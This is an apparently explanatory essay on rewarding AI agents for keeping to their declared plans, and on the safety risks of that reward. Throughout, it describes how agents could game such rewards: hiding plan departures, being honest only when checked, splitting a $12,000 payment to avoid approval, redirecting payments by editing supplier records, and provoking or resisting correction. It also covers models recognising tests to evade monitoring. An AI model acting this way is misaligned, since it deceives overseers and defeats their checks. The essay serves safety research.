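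A badly designed consistency reward could work the same way as Google's penalty, although that penalty was not a consistency reward. If a checker reads an agent's reasoning to see whether it kept to its plan, and withholds the reward when the agent mentions a departure, the agent can earn the reward by departing without mentioning it. Leaving out the departure doesn't help the agent if the checker instead compares the plan with the bank's records or the edited files.

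Explanation training also influences what a model says, but it rewards the model for admitting to a bad habit, whereas the penalty in Google's run discouraged admissions. The developer must therefore ensure that an honest report of a departure never earns less reward than a false report of compliance, even when the checker misses the departure.

### A model that knows too well who it is

The most serious safety objection to consistency training, set out in a position paper by Pres, Li and colleagues, is that it could make a model better at pursuing aims of its own. A model could in principle learn each link between a behaviour and its description separately. But as training demands consistency across more situations, longer periods and more general descriptions, it increasingly favours a self-model, because learning a single account of "who I am" and deriving the descriptions from it is more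 efficient.

A self-model would let the system connect general knowledge about AI with its present situation. It may know from its training data that developers test models before release, and with a self-model it can infer that it is one of those models and that the current conversation may be a test. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, are among those who find this ability worrying, and they propose building AI that explains the world without acting in it. The ability could help the system plan further ahead and act more strategically. If the model also had harmful aims, it could behave well whenever it expected someone to check.

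A consistency reward might not penalise a model that is honest only when checked. If the model describes itself as honest and acts honestly in every run the trainer checks, it gets a perfect score, because its behaviour in unchecked runs doesn't affect the score.

Pres, Li and colleagues reply that a model trained to describe itself faithfully should be easier to oversee. Developers normally have to search for deception with many adversarial tests, but such a model might report that it intends to deceive. They cite work by Betley and colleagues in which models reported their own misalignment. They also argue that a deceptive strategy is harder to sustain when it has to stay consistent across a wide range of questions and tests. They still want separate tests for deception, hidden subgoals and awareness of being tested.

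The reply works best where the trainer can check the model's statements against independent evidence of its actions. Where the trainer sees only what the model reveals, the reward favours a coherent story, whether or not it is true. Pres, Li and colleagues concede that a model's explanations can be consistent with its visible behaviour without being honest, and that plausible reasons easily persuade people. They therefore advise developers to use human judgements of consistency sparingly.

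The existing evidence on this objection is indirect. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions of their own tendencies barely tracked their measured behaviour, so the models they tested had no reliable account of themselves to exploit. However, OpenAI has observed an increase in "metagaming" across alignment tests, capability tests and games. It uses the term for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it is given. OpenAI considers metagaming harmless in itself but necessary for getting around monitoring. It was not studying consistency training, so its finding suggests that models can learn to think about oversight without a consistency reward. It is not yet known how much such a reward would add.

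Researchers could measure the effect of *w* directly by training several copies of a model that differ only in *w*, plus one that gets only explanation training. They could then compare how often the copies recognise a test, whether the copies behave differently when they believe nobody is watching, and whether they accept a correction that contradicts an earlier declaration. A copy that recognises more tests but behaves the same outside them would be less alarming than one that changes its behaviour.

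Developers should measure resistance to correction separately, because an agent could come to resist correction for two reasons. An agent that obeys an instruction to stop loses the reward for matching its prediction. It might also learn from training that it is the sort of agent that finishes what it announced. Removing the first incentive is difficult. If corrected runs earn no consistency reward, the agent loses by being corrected, but if they earn the full reward, an agent that is about to miss its prediction gains by provoking a correction. Giving corrected runs the agent's usual average reward, say 0.9*w* if it matches nine times in ten, removes the incentive on average, but an agent that already knows it will miss still gains. Developers can reduce that problem by setting the reward for a corrected run before the agent has learned anything about the case.

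The objection depends on how broadly, as well as how strongly, training rewards consistency. A reward that covers only the payee, amount and date of a payment puts little pressure on a model to form a general account of itself, compared with one that covers its values, habits and plans across every kind of task. A developer who takes the objection seriously can therefore reward consistency heavily for a few actions without rewarding it everywhere.

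### Designs that soften the trade-off

Conditional forecasts and updating only the forecast both reduce how strongly the reward pushes an agent towards rigidity. A developer can also change which acts the reward covers and what the agent may do when its plan no longer fits.

Firm limits on a few actions leave the agent free in everything else it does. They are easy to check, and software can often enforce them without any consistency reward. But they can work badly in cases nobody foresaw. An agent forbidden to pay new accounts, for example, will fail to pay a supplier that has changed accounts because its bank closed. An agent can also obey a limit while defeating its purpose. If payments above $5,000 need approval, it might pay a $12,000 invoice in three instalments of $4,000. The limit should therefore apply to the total paid to each supplier over a period, and somebody has to keep looking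 for other ways around it.

Under a notice rule, the agent may depart from its plan if it first announces the change and makes a new declaration. This suits the payments agent, because a $5 phone call removes most of a $300 risk. It works badly for the programming agent, because an interruption takes 15 minutes, while a sensible choice between keeping the plan and switching loses less than nine minutes on average, whatever the probability that the fault lies elsewhere. Frequent requests also tire the people who answer them, and a clerk who has approved 50 genuine changes in a row may stop making the phone call.

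The easiest way to exploit a rule that rewards notice of changes is to announce them at the last moment. Agents almost always do what they state immediately before acting, so a late announcement earns the reward and warns nobody. The developer can require a minimum period of notice or deduct a few points for each announced change. But the deduction must not exceed what the agent would lose on average by changing course silently. If a silent change loses the agent 50 points when caught, and the checker catches one in five, the average loss is 10 points, so deducting more than 10 for an announced change encourages concealment.

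Penalties that rise with the stakes let the developer hold the payments agent to its plan without restricting the programmer. But someone has to grade the actions, and the grades may be wrong. An agent could also look for a low-graded action with a high-stakes effect. Suppose redirecting a payment carries a heavy penalty but editing a supplier's record counts as clerical work. The agent can declare that it will pay "the account on file", change which account is on file, and then pay that account as declared. Grading actions by their effects prevents this but takes more work. A heavy penalty also gives an agent a reason to declare as little as possible, so the developer should specify what each declaration must contain.

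It seems fairer to give the agent credit when new information justified departing from its prediction. In deciding which departures qualify, a judge should consider only what the agent could have known when it acted. Otherwise, the judge would reward lucky gambles and give no credit for a sensible precaution against a fraud that never happened. The judge should also rely on logs more than on the agent's explanation, since rewarding good explanations trains the agent to write persuasive ones, which may not be accurate. Singh and colleagues saw a related failure when a reward for labels that suggested careful diagnosis lowered the success rate on altered tasks.

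The size of the credit also matters. If a match earns 1 and a warranted departure earns 1.2, the agent earns most by declaring plans it expects to abandon. It could announce a train it suspects the operator will cancel, then collect the extra 0.2 for switching to the coach. If both earn 1, this advantage disappears. The agent may still declare plans carelessly, because a bad plan doesn't reduce its reward if it has a good reason to depart from it, so the developer should score the quality of the original plan separately.

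Finally, a developer can test the agent in altered environments before each increase in *w*, and stop raising *w* when the warranted deviation rate begins to fall. Reporting this rate with the unwarranted rate shows whether the last increase removed pointless changes of plan or useful ones. The main drawback is the number of runs required. A tester needs roughly 700 altered runs at each weight to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%. The tests also cover only the kinds of change the testers thought of, and an agent that recognises a test may adapt during it but keep to its plan elsewhere. Testers can hold back some kinds of alteration from training and take others from real incidents.

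Developers should also save a copy of the model before each increase in *w*, because an agent that becomes rigid may stay rigid after they lower *w* again. If that happens, restoring the earlier copy is safer than trying to train the flexibility back in.
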